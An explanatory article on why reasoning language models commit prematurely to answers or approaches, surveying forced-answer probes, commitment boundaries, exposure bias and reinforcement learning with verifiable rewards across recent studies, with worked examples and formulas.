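# Why autoregressive training and reinforcement learning favor premature commitment in reasoning

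## What does it mean for a reasoning model to commit too early?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. Long traces have brought large gains on mathematics, science and programming problems, partly because they give the model room to check its work and change course. But models often commit prematurely, which means they settle on an answer or approach before their reasoning supports it and keep it even when later reasoning should overturn it. Most of the proposed causes lie in training, either in how models learn to predict text or in the reinforcement learning that follows.

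An invented example shows the pattern. A drawer holds three red socks and two blue ones, and the question asks for the chance that two socks taken out blindly are both red. The model writes:

> Three of the five socks are red, so each draw gives red with probability 3/5. Two draws give 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. Let me check by listing pairs. Three of the ten possible pairs are both red, which gives 3/10, not 9/25. But the list ignores the order of the draws, so the two figures need not match. The answer is 9/25.

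The right answer is 3/10. After one red sock is drawn, two of the remaining four are red, so the probability is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. The excuse about order is also false, because counting ordered draws gives 6/20, which equals 3/10.

### Fixing, lock-in and failed recovery

Writers on the subject often conflate three things that happen in the sock trace. The first is early fixing of the answer, as the model gives 9/25 in the second sentence and never changes it. The second is lock-in to an approach, as the model treats the draws as independent and does not reconsider. The third is failed recovery, as the model's check produces the right figure but the model finds a reason to discard it.

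Each of these can occur without the others. A model may settle on an answer before it has any approach, because the question resembles others in its training data. It may commit to a long algebraic substitution but not settle on an answer until the last line. It may also fail to recover without having committed early, as when it notices an error near the end of a trace and leaves it uncorrected.

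Researchers detect early commitment with forced-answer probes, which cut a reasoning trace off partway and make the model answer immediately. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, after every sentence and found that its answer changed in only 32% of queries. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) studied cases where the model's answer was wrong before any reasoning. With full reasoning, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in 26% of these cases on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and in 62% on MuSR, a set of puzzles told as stories. Part of that gap may arise because MuSR questions offer fewer options, which makes repeating a wrong answer by chance more likely.

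The clearest evidence for lock-in comes from experiments that impose it. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 grid puzzles with some opening moves already written. The moves followed either the correct solution or a legal path that diverged from it at the first move, which the researchers cut off before it visibly broke any rule. The bad opening lowered accuracy by 20.8 percentage points on one kind of puzzle and 11.3 on another. Because the model did not choose the path, these figures measure the effect of a bad start but not how often a model makes one.

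Evidence is mixed on how well models recover from early mistakes. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions to competition problems, slightly changed the resulting number and placed the text at the start of a trace. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then reached the right answer in 28.5% of cases, compared with 94.8% when the number was unchanged. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted entire wrong solutions and found that adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy considerably, but it remained far below what the models achieved from scratch.

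Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, found nearly the reverse. At 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence announcing a mistake and giving a new, wrong answer. The model still finished with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the sentence. Their problems were easier than those used by Liao and colleagues, and they left the model's correct working in place before the false sentence, whereas Liao and colleagues changed the result of the working itself. A model seems to recover well when the text still contains sound reasoning for the right answer, and badly when the error is in the reasoning itself.

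In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured commitment and recovery separately on the same traces. A language model with access to the correct answers marked the earliest passage that contained a wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption that restricted everything after it. The researchers then cut the traces at different places and sampled new continuations. On these hard problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 17.5% of the time when it continued from just before the wrong commitment, and 6.7% of the time when it continued from a later attempt to repair its work.

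Published rates of premature commitment depend heavily on which of these things the researchers counted. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, call commitment premature when the wrong option takes the lead by the midpoint of the trace and never loses it. This early fixing occurred in 33.8% of the errors of a model that reasons about images. Maniparambil and colleagues use the same term for a provably wrong puzzle configuration that persists for three or more steps, and found it in 32% of failed traces. The two rates are similar only by coincidence. Chen and colleagues counted any wrong commitment that the later text failed to undo, and found a rate of 89% on a deliberately hard set of mathematics problems.

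### When deciding early is reasonable

A model that already knows the answer doesn't need to reason to reach it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from the models' internal activations partway through a trace. On MMLU-Redux, where most exam questions test recall, the classifiers predicted the answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Stopping the models once a classifier was confident shortened traces by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

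Reopening a settled question also carries a small risk. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which their small model had a correct answer and ran four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer.

An early answer changes how a reader should interpret the text that follows. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes such text as advocacy, meaning coherent argument for a conclusion that the argument did not produce. It can look equally thorough whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Settling on an answer early is premature commitment only when the answer lacked support and the model then kept it despite good reasons to drop it. The sock trace meets both conditions.

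### How a model writes and learns to write

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time and conditions each on the question and on all the text so far. If $x$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole sequence is a product:

$$\pi(a_{1:T} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

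If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it, their joint probability is the product, 0.36. As Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, any distribution over sequences can be written as a product of this kind, so the formula doesn't by itself rule out any pattern of reasoning. In ordinary generation, however, the model cannot erase what it has written. Once it writes "9/25", that figure is part of the context for every later token, and the model can retract it only by writing more.

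Models first learn to write by predicting existing text. The next-token loss adds up how surprising each actual token was to the model:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it gave 0.5 adds 0.69. Training adjusts the model to make the total small. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens in the training text, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

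Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to demonstrations, which are questions paired with responses for the model to imitate. For a reasoning model, the demonstrations are whole traces, often written by a stronger model. The R1-Distill models in several experiments above learned from traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A model can also be trained on its own solutions. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from the model, kept the shortest correct one and trained the model on it.

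Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces imitation with trial and error. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how to train open language models after pretraining, introduced the name. Earlier methods scored responses with a learned reward model. In RLVR, a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one, and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise.

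The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out step by step. For each question the model samples a group of traces. The checker gives trace $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that trace did than the rest of its group:

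$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight traces are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct trace gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If all eight traces are correct, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal. The model therefore learns nothing from a question on which every sampled trace takes the same wrong approach to a wrong answer.

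Every token of a trace receives the same advantage. If that advantage is +1.73, the decisive step gets +1.73, and so does a useless detour or a sentence that dismisses a contradiction. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) observes that useful and redundant actions also receive identical signals when AI agents operate software through its screen interface.

### Measuring variety

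Two measures recur in research on whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model tries. In reinforcement learning the "policy" is the rule that picks actions, which here means the model picking tokens. Policy entropy is the average, over positions in the text, of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, a_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, a_{<t})\right)$$

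The shorthand $a_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position $t$. The entropy at a position is 1.39 if four tokens each have probability 0.25, but 0.17 if one has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, describe entropy collapse as a steep fall in entropy during RLVR, when probability concentrates on a few tokens. They also found that models with lower entropy produced less varied responses.

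The other measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ independently sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and researchers average the result over many problems. In practice they do not know $p$. They draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, which estimates the same quantity without bias.

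Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem on half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts, the first model stays at 0.5 because its failures repeat, while the second reaches 0.996. One would expect such a gap if a model took the same wrong approach every time. However, Rath and colleagues stress that the measure depends only on $p$, so a model with one route to the right answer scores the same as a model with ten if they succeed equally often.

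### Four proposed causes

Training on finished text may leave a model unprepared to continue from its own mistakes. The model may also generate text that agrees with what is already in the trace, including errors, an effect known as self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may reduce policy entropy until most sampled traces take the same approach. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, may reinforce choosing an answer first and then justifying it as much as working the answer out.

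## How early do models settle on an answer, and how often is it wrong?

Reasoning models often reach their final answer halfway through the trace. Generating the rest takes more time and money, which is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model has missed a chance to correct it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both when the answer stops changing and whether it is correct.

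### How a forced-answer probe works

Researchers let the model write a whole trace and record its final answer. They then cut the trace short at different points, often after each sentence. At each cut, they add the marker that ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model completes, usually with its most probable tokens. The model has settled at the earliest cut where its answer, and the answer at every later cut, matches the final one.

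If the sock trace were cut after its second sentence, the model would probably answer 9/25. After the fourth sentence, where the list of pairs gives 3/10, it might well answer 3/10, and one sentence later 9/25 again. Someone who probed only after the second and fifth sentences would see no change. Infrequent probing misses changes in practice too. When Zhou and colleagues probed 240 traces every 512 tokens, they found five in which an early correct answer turned wrong, and probing every 256 tokens raised the count to seven.

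An answer that stays the same after reasoning may reflect knowledge rather than premature commitment. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model answered forecasting questions with and without reasoning. Its answer without reasoning matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. This agreement would be expected if the model ignored its reasoning, but also if its first answer was already as good as it could get. When the model answered without reasoning, it spread its probability over several candidates, and reasoning mostly concentrated that probability on the leading one.

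The probe can also produce a guess that the model would never have given unprompted, because the added phrase forces an answer even if the model hasn't reached one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives an example from addition. Two training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B got 98% and 99% of 100 sums right with no reasoning. When cut off two-thirds of the way through their own traces, they got 17% and 19% right, and with the reasoning complete, 95% and 89%. The models could still add, but a half-finished trace tends to end in a column result or a partial total, and a model told to answer at that point may report it. Dalton therefore distinguishes between whether the model can give the right answer now and whether its answer stays right at every later cut, which a single probe cannot tell apart.

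Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted a false sentence in correct traces. Answers forced right after that sentence were correct in only 32% of cases and repeated the planted error in 64%, although nearly all the traces went on to finish correctly. A probe at that point would have recorded a temporary change of answer.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the probe sentence by sentence to three open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The tasks were two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and the graduate science questions of GPQA-Diamond. At each cut $i$ they recorded the model's confidence $p_i$, based on the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

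$$i^* = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The size of the largest jump in confidence shows that models commit suddenly. The definition alone doesn't show this, because any series of numbers has a largest jump. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence remained near its starting level, then rose within one sentence to near its final level and stayed high.

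Where the boundary fell varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 often crossed it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, about 41% had passed through at least one other answer that the model held with some confidence and then dropped. So models do revise their answers, but mostly before the boundary. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after it as before, so they are a poor guide to whether an answer could still change.

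To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in AIME traces by up to five. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the text up to the boundary, and in 95% when they altered a fifth of those after it. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the altered early text stood alone, while the altered late text followed an intact derivation. Altering half of the late numbers changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues' description of the late text as epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, therefore fits the lighter alteration better than the heavier one.

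The same paper reports that stopping at the boundary could cut traces by up to 55%. Probing every sentence takes too much compute for ordinary use, so the researchers trained a small classifier to recognize the boundary from the model's internal activations. The 55% is the median saving for Gemma 4 on MATH-500, where the classifier missed the boundary in a quarter of the traces. Qwen3-14B reached the same figure on one other task. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the classifier's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

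These results cover only selected traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace in which reasoning did little to raise the model's confidence in the correct answer. In most of the remaining traces, the reasoning worked. The boundary in such a trace usually marks the point where the model found the answer, so the commitment is not premature.

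### How much text comes after the answer?

Wang and Zhu (2026) give a larger estimate in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, where 52–88% of tokens come after the answer is recoverable. They tested Qwen3 models of two sizes, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. They cut each trace at nine points and let the model continue freely eight times from each, instead of forcing an answer. They counted the answer as recoverable once at least six of the eight continuations were correct (seven with thinking off). The share was 52–75% on MATH-500 and 85–88% on programming problems.

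The two methods give very different results on the same text. A tenth of the way through Qwen3-32B's traces, the answer was recoverable on 70% of problems, but a forced answer was right on only 34%. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50, and the forced answer was 50. Another set $f(x) = 2^x$ and asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications of $f$.

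Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it, but six correct attempts out of eight may show only that the problem is within the model's ability. A model that continues freely can do all the remaining work in the continuation. Qwen3-32B solved 82% of these problems in a single full attempt, so many would presumably have counted as recoverable before the first word of reasoning. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because its earliest cut was at 10%. The 52–88% is better taken as an upper estimate of surplus text than as the share that follows a decision.

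How much of a reasoning trace is surplus also depends on the question. Boppana and colleagues, in work published by the interpretability company Goodfire, also had a second language model infer the answer from the trace's text alone. On the recall questions, where their activation classifiers could often find the answer from the start, the second model lagged well behind. On GPQA-Diamond, the classifiers and the second model improved together, as expected if the reasoning model is working out the answer as it writes.

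Wang and Zhu's figures are consistent with this. The answer became recoverable 13% of the way through the trace on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 63% of the way through on the hardest. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty, but they had already removed the questions that need no reasoning, where Boppana and colleagues saw the earliest answers.

### When the early answer is wrong

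None of these timings separates right answers from wrong ones. Pan and colleagues looked only at errors. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer multiple-choice questions about images, and scored every option before the reasoning began, a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and at the end. Their rate of 33.8% counts cases where a wrong option led from the midpoint or earlier until the end.

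Averaged over the errors, the correct option was slightly ahead before any reasoning, at 0.285 against 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. So in the typical error, the wrong option took a narrow lead early in the reasoning, rather than before it, and kept that lead to the end.

The model also had grounds to abandon its wrong answer. The researchers swapped the image for a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how much each option's score depended on the real image. By the end of the trace, the real image supported the correct option more, and the wrong option less, than at the start. The measurement lacks a comparison with correct answers. If the model also settles on its correct answers by the midpoint, perhaps even more often, then settling early is not in itself a warning sign.

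The 32% rate in *TopoBench* has a different weakness, which is that it counts failures where premature commitment was present, whether or not it caused them. Maniparambil and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read 455 failed puzzle traces and attach up to three fault labels to each. They then tested the effect of individual faults by injecting them. Repeated reasoning appeared in 33% of failures, yet adding it to a correct opening had no measurable effect. Moves that break a puzzle's rules appeared in only 4%, but adding one cut accuracy by roughly 11 points. Premature commitment was both common and damaging, since wrong opening moves reduced accuracy by at least as much. It is therefore a plausible cause of many of the failures that carry the label, though the injected openings were wrong from the first move and the model's own mistakes may begin later. Telling the model to plan ahead, or showing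 it examples of recovery, brought no significant improvement on the hard puzzles.

The most lopsided result comes from a single question. *Committed Before Reasoning* asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away to wash a car. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In 210 runs, across five system prompts and with thinking on and off, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation 6 times. Thinking helped a little, since nine of the ten correct answers came with it on. It had looked far more useful in an earlier round, but only because a 1,024-token limit cut off many traces before they reached an answer. In one typical trace, the model briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash but did not pursue it.

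The experiment shows that a model can keep giving the same wrong answer across repeated attempts, and that it can touch on the decisive fact without using it. The experiment cannot establish a general rate, because models are known to get this question wrong. It is also uncertain whether the model decided on its answer first. It may have misread the problem as a choice about short trips and reasoned sensibly from there, which would be lock-in to an approach rather than an answer.

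### How much depends on the first step?

Liao and colleagues sampled 64 traces for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They then compared sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning, and found that the first step resembled the model's final conclusion more than any later step did.

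They then forced an answer after the first step and checked whether its correctness predicted that of the final answer. They excluded problems that the model always or never solved, because final correctness doesn't vary on those, which left 38 problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When the answer after the first step was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, and the correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60. Some of this must reflect difficulty, because both answers are more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. But the gap persisted when they grouped the problems by how often the model solved them. It was 43% among the hardest problems and 33% among the easiest.

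A correlation can't show that the first step causes the errors, so the team also started traces from an altered solution. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%, a smaller drop than the distilled model's. Both results probably overstate the influence of an ordinary first step, because the inserted text was the model's own final write-up with the answer changed by 1 or 10, so it looked like a finished solution. In a benchmark that the same team built from questions with flawed first steps, the largest drop among eight open models was 11.4%.

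The first step can help predict which attempts are worth continuing. The researchers generated 64 openings per problem, scored them with a separate reward model and continued only the most promising. This matched the accuracy of a majority vote over all 64 full traces with up to 70% less computation. The opening is evidently enough to identify many attempts that would have failed, or at least added nothing to the vote.

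### Are later beliefs predictable from the first?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that works even on questions whose answers a program can't check. It relies on the fact that changes in a rational person's belief should average out to zero, whatever the starting point. If someone gives an event a 70% chance but expects further thought to raise that to 80%, they should already say 80%. A quantity whose expected change is always zero is called a martingale.

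The test has a language model read the reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it favors a claim at each stage. A regression then relates the change in belief to the belief before it:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, $\varepsilon$ is the part the line doesn't explain, and the slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so views move further in the direction they already leaned. If $M$ is 0.05, the gap between a belief of 0.9 and a belief of 0.1 grows by 0.04 on average at each step.

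He et al. tested six models, each with three system prompts, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on the contested opinions. A prompt that called for critical thinking barely lowered it. On the forecasting questions, setups with higher scores made less accurate predictions.

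However, a positive score does not prove stubbornness. A model that starts at "perhaps 60%" and becomes more confident as it reasons would also score above zero, and its final belief might be better than its first. The link between the scores and poor forecasts is evidence against this explanation, but the team did not find the same link for the paper decisions. They included DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were positive throughout, but did not systematically study whether reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens the tendency.

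### Error or surplus text?

In mathematics, most of what a model writes after an early answer seems unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues calculated the effect of a perfect stopping rule, which uses the correct answers to end each trace at the best point. It would have saved 39% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.8 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. Few of the wrong answers in long traces therefore come from the model abandoning a correct one.

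Models that were still writing generally had not settled on an answer either. Accuracy among unfinished traces falls as they get longer because the easy problems finish first, leaving the hard ones, so the drop need not mean that overthinking does harm. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same traces from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20 points in the larger.

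These savings can hide errors, because stopping early also preserves accuracy when the later text would have left wrong answers wrong. The image questions of Pan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a model settles early on a wrong answer. Their model missed 24% of the questions on its best multiple-choice benchmark and 63% on its worst. If it had settled on about a third of those wrong answers by the midpoint on each benchmark, early errors affected between 8% and 21% of all questions. That share grows with the difficulty of the task, and hard problems also have less surplus text to cut.

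## Does training on finished text leave a model unprepared for its own mistakes?

A textbook's solution to the sock problem gives the answer 3/10 and leaves out any wrong attempt, such as 9/25, that the author corrected before publication. Such text contains few examples of a writer recovering from an error. When a model trained on it solves problems by itself, it makes errors and has to continue from them. This mismatch, called exposure bias, might explain premature commitment, if models keep wrong answers because their training text includes so few corrections.

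The usual claim is that a model writes worse after its own text than after text of the kind it trained on, and that the damage builds up as the text gets longer. This buildup would matter most for reasoning traces that run to thousands of tokens. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined the two parts of the claim separately.

### From driving to writing

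Researchers first encountered the problem in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. The simplest method, behavior cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate prediction of what the expert did, given what the expert saw. A good driver's recordings mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. If a car trained on them drifts toward the edge, it sees views that the recordings lack, so it steers worse and drifts further.

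Ross and Bagnell analyzed this drift in 2010, as Foster, Block and Misra recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Suppose the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations an expert would reach, and the task takes $T$ steps. The expected number of bad steps is $T\varepsilon$ if each error affects only the step on which it happens, but it can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ if one error ruins every step after it. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, a 100-step run spends 4.9 steps off course on average, and a 200-step run spends 18.8, nearly four times as many.

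In 2011 Ross and others proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on those labels. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies this method to a search model that looks up several documents in a row. If the model chooses a wrong passage, that passage stays in the query for every later search, much as a wrong figure stays in a reasoning trace.

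DAgger's advantage depends on what Foster and colleagues call recoverability, the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that amount is small, the guaranteed limit on DAgger's loss grows in proportion to length instead of its square. A wrong step in written reasoning adds little loss in this sense, because an expert who inherited the sock trace after "9/25" could write that the draws are not independent and start again, using a few more tokens. A model can do the same if it has learned to correct itself.

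Language models inherited the problem because next-token training, also called teacher forcing, is behavior cloning with a particular loss, as Arora, El Asri and colleagues showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). Researchers proposed several remedies from 2015 on, which *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) summarizes. Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces the true tokens in the training context with tokens sampled from the model. Ranzato and colleagues instead trained models directly on the score used to evaluate whole outputs. But teacher forcing remained the standard, and He and colleagues cite several comparisons in which alternatives produced worse text.

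### Errors and recoveries

A short calculation shows why recovery deserves as much attention as accuracy. Suppose each step of a trace goes wrong with probability 1%, and a trace that has gone wrong never recovers. The chance that it is still sound after 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Now suppose that a trace that has gone wrong returns to a sound path with probability 5% at each later step. In the long run, as many traces go wrong at each step as recover. If $s$ is the share on track, $e$ the error rate and $r$ the recovery rate, then $s\,e = (1-s)\,r$, and so

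$$s = \frac{r}{e + r} = \frac{0.05}{0.01 + 0.05} \approx 83\%$$

| Error rate per step | Recovery rate per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | none | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 91% |

A model that cannot recover from errors fails almost every long problem, even with half the error rate. Once it can recover, length stops mattering, and doubling the recovery rate helps exactly as much as halving the error rate. Real traces are less regular because some errors are much harder to notice than others, so the traces still off track after 50 steps are probably the least likely to recover.

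In practice, models differ both in how often they fail and in how often they recover. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared "thinking" models, which write long traces, with ordinary instruction-following models. It counted a recovery when a model reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On the image-question benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, the thinking models did better because they failed less. Logical failures occurred in 32–45% of their traces, compared with 53–55% for the ordinary models, and recovery was about equally common. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered two to three times as often. On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, the ordinary models recovered more often and had higher overall accuracy. Both kinds were right on 96–99% of LogiQA2 traces with no detected failure, so the difference in accuracy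 arose in traces that contained one.

### Must errors grow with length?

The calculation assumes that the error rate per step is the same in a long text as in a short one. Foster and colleagues proved that next-token training need not behave like that. They measured how far the trained model $\hat\pi$ is from the expert $\pi^*$ by comparing the probabilities that each gives to every complete text $z$:

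$$D^2 = \sum_z \left(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(z)} - \sqrt{P_{\pi^*}(z)}\right)^2$$

This squared Hellinger distance is 0 when the two write identically. Minimizing the next-token loss is the same as choosing the model that makes the complete training texts most probable, and standard results for that kind of estimate bound the distance without reference to length. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the bound on performance is

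$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected score, $R$ the highest possible total score, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate models, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. If only the final answer earns a point, $R$ is 1. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the model scores at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert, whether the texts have 100 steps or 10,000.

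The proof depends on the first point where the model departs from the expert. The two have written the same text until then, so the demonstrations always cover that point. If training makes any departure in a whole text unlikely, the model seldom reaches the unfamiliar situations where errors would accumulate. Keeping departures unlikely in a longer text requires a lower error rate per step, but a longer text also provides more evidence for learning to achieve that rate.

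Human writers and reasoning models don't always make the same choice in the same situation. When experts vary in this way, the guaranteed limit on the loss shrinks more slowly as demonstrations accumulate, but it still doesn't depend on length if the total score has a fixed maximum. The team's experiments were broadly consistent with this. Models that imitated trained agents in a simulated walking task and an Atari game did no worse on longer runs. Results for small transformers that generated text were largely the same, with some complications.

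The theorem has two conditions. The same parameters must serve at every step, as they do in a transformer. The expert must also be among the candidate models, so that some setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when none does. In their example, the best available model is within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, but next-token training picks one whose squared distance is at least of the order of

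$$\min(1,\ \varepsilon^2 T)$$

If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001, the chosen model can be about as far from the expert as possible once texts reach around a thousand tokens, even though a much better model was available. The worse model can have the lower loss because the loss adds a penalty for every token, so a few long texts that the better model predicts badly can outweigh all the rest.

Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that changing the loss helps only to a limited extent. Any method that fits the model position by position has a worst case in which its error exceeds the best achievable by a factor that grows in proportion to the text's length. Every sum of per-token losses fits the model this way when the positions share no parameters. So do some of the interactive methods related to DAgger, so training on the learner's own text does not necessarily avoid the problem. Another estimator,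 which compares candidates on whole texts, keeps the factor constant but takes far too much computation to use.

This barrier is weaker than it sounds. The proof uses models that, unlike transformers, share no parameters between positions, and the best achievable error in its example is $2^{-T}$. At 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The earlier example, whose error is $\varepsilon^2 T$, is more worrying in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that it may apply when a weaker student model is trained on a strong teacher's text. The R1-Distill models were trained this way.

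Neither theorem addresses whether a model can recover from its mistakes. In the favorable one, the model succeeds because it rarely leaves the expert's path, so the guarantee would hold even if every departure led to failure. A model that copied the expert perfectly would also never correct a mistake if the expert's texts contain no corrections.

### What happens when a model continues its own text

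He et al. tested for exposure bias directly. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 words, either taken from real articles or written by the model. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been clearly better. On standard measures of text quality and variety, they were better by about 1% at most, and the gap did not grow with the length of the passage. For 20-word passages, human raters gave the continuations an average quality score of 3.74 out of 5 after real text and 3.72 after the model's own text. They rated continuations of real text about 3% higher for how well they fitted the passage, but some of that gap reflects the poorer quality of the model's passages.

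The model also recovered from errors far worse than its own. When He et al. shuffled the words of a real passage, the quality of the model's continuation fell by 6–10% at first, but the gap shrank as the model kept writing. They suggest that this self-recovery may prevent small errors from accumulating.

This recovery is limited, however. After a scrambled passage about an air force officer, the model produced fluent sentences about wing commanders and victories, but the measures did not check whether they were true. The researchers point out that a model that ignored all preceding words would pass their test perfectly, because errors in those words could not affect its output. A reasoning model can't avoid the effects of earlier errors this way, because it has to depend on its earlier steps.

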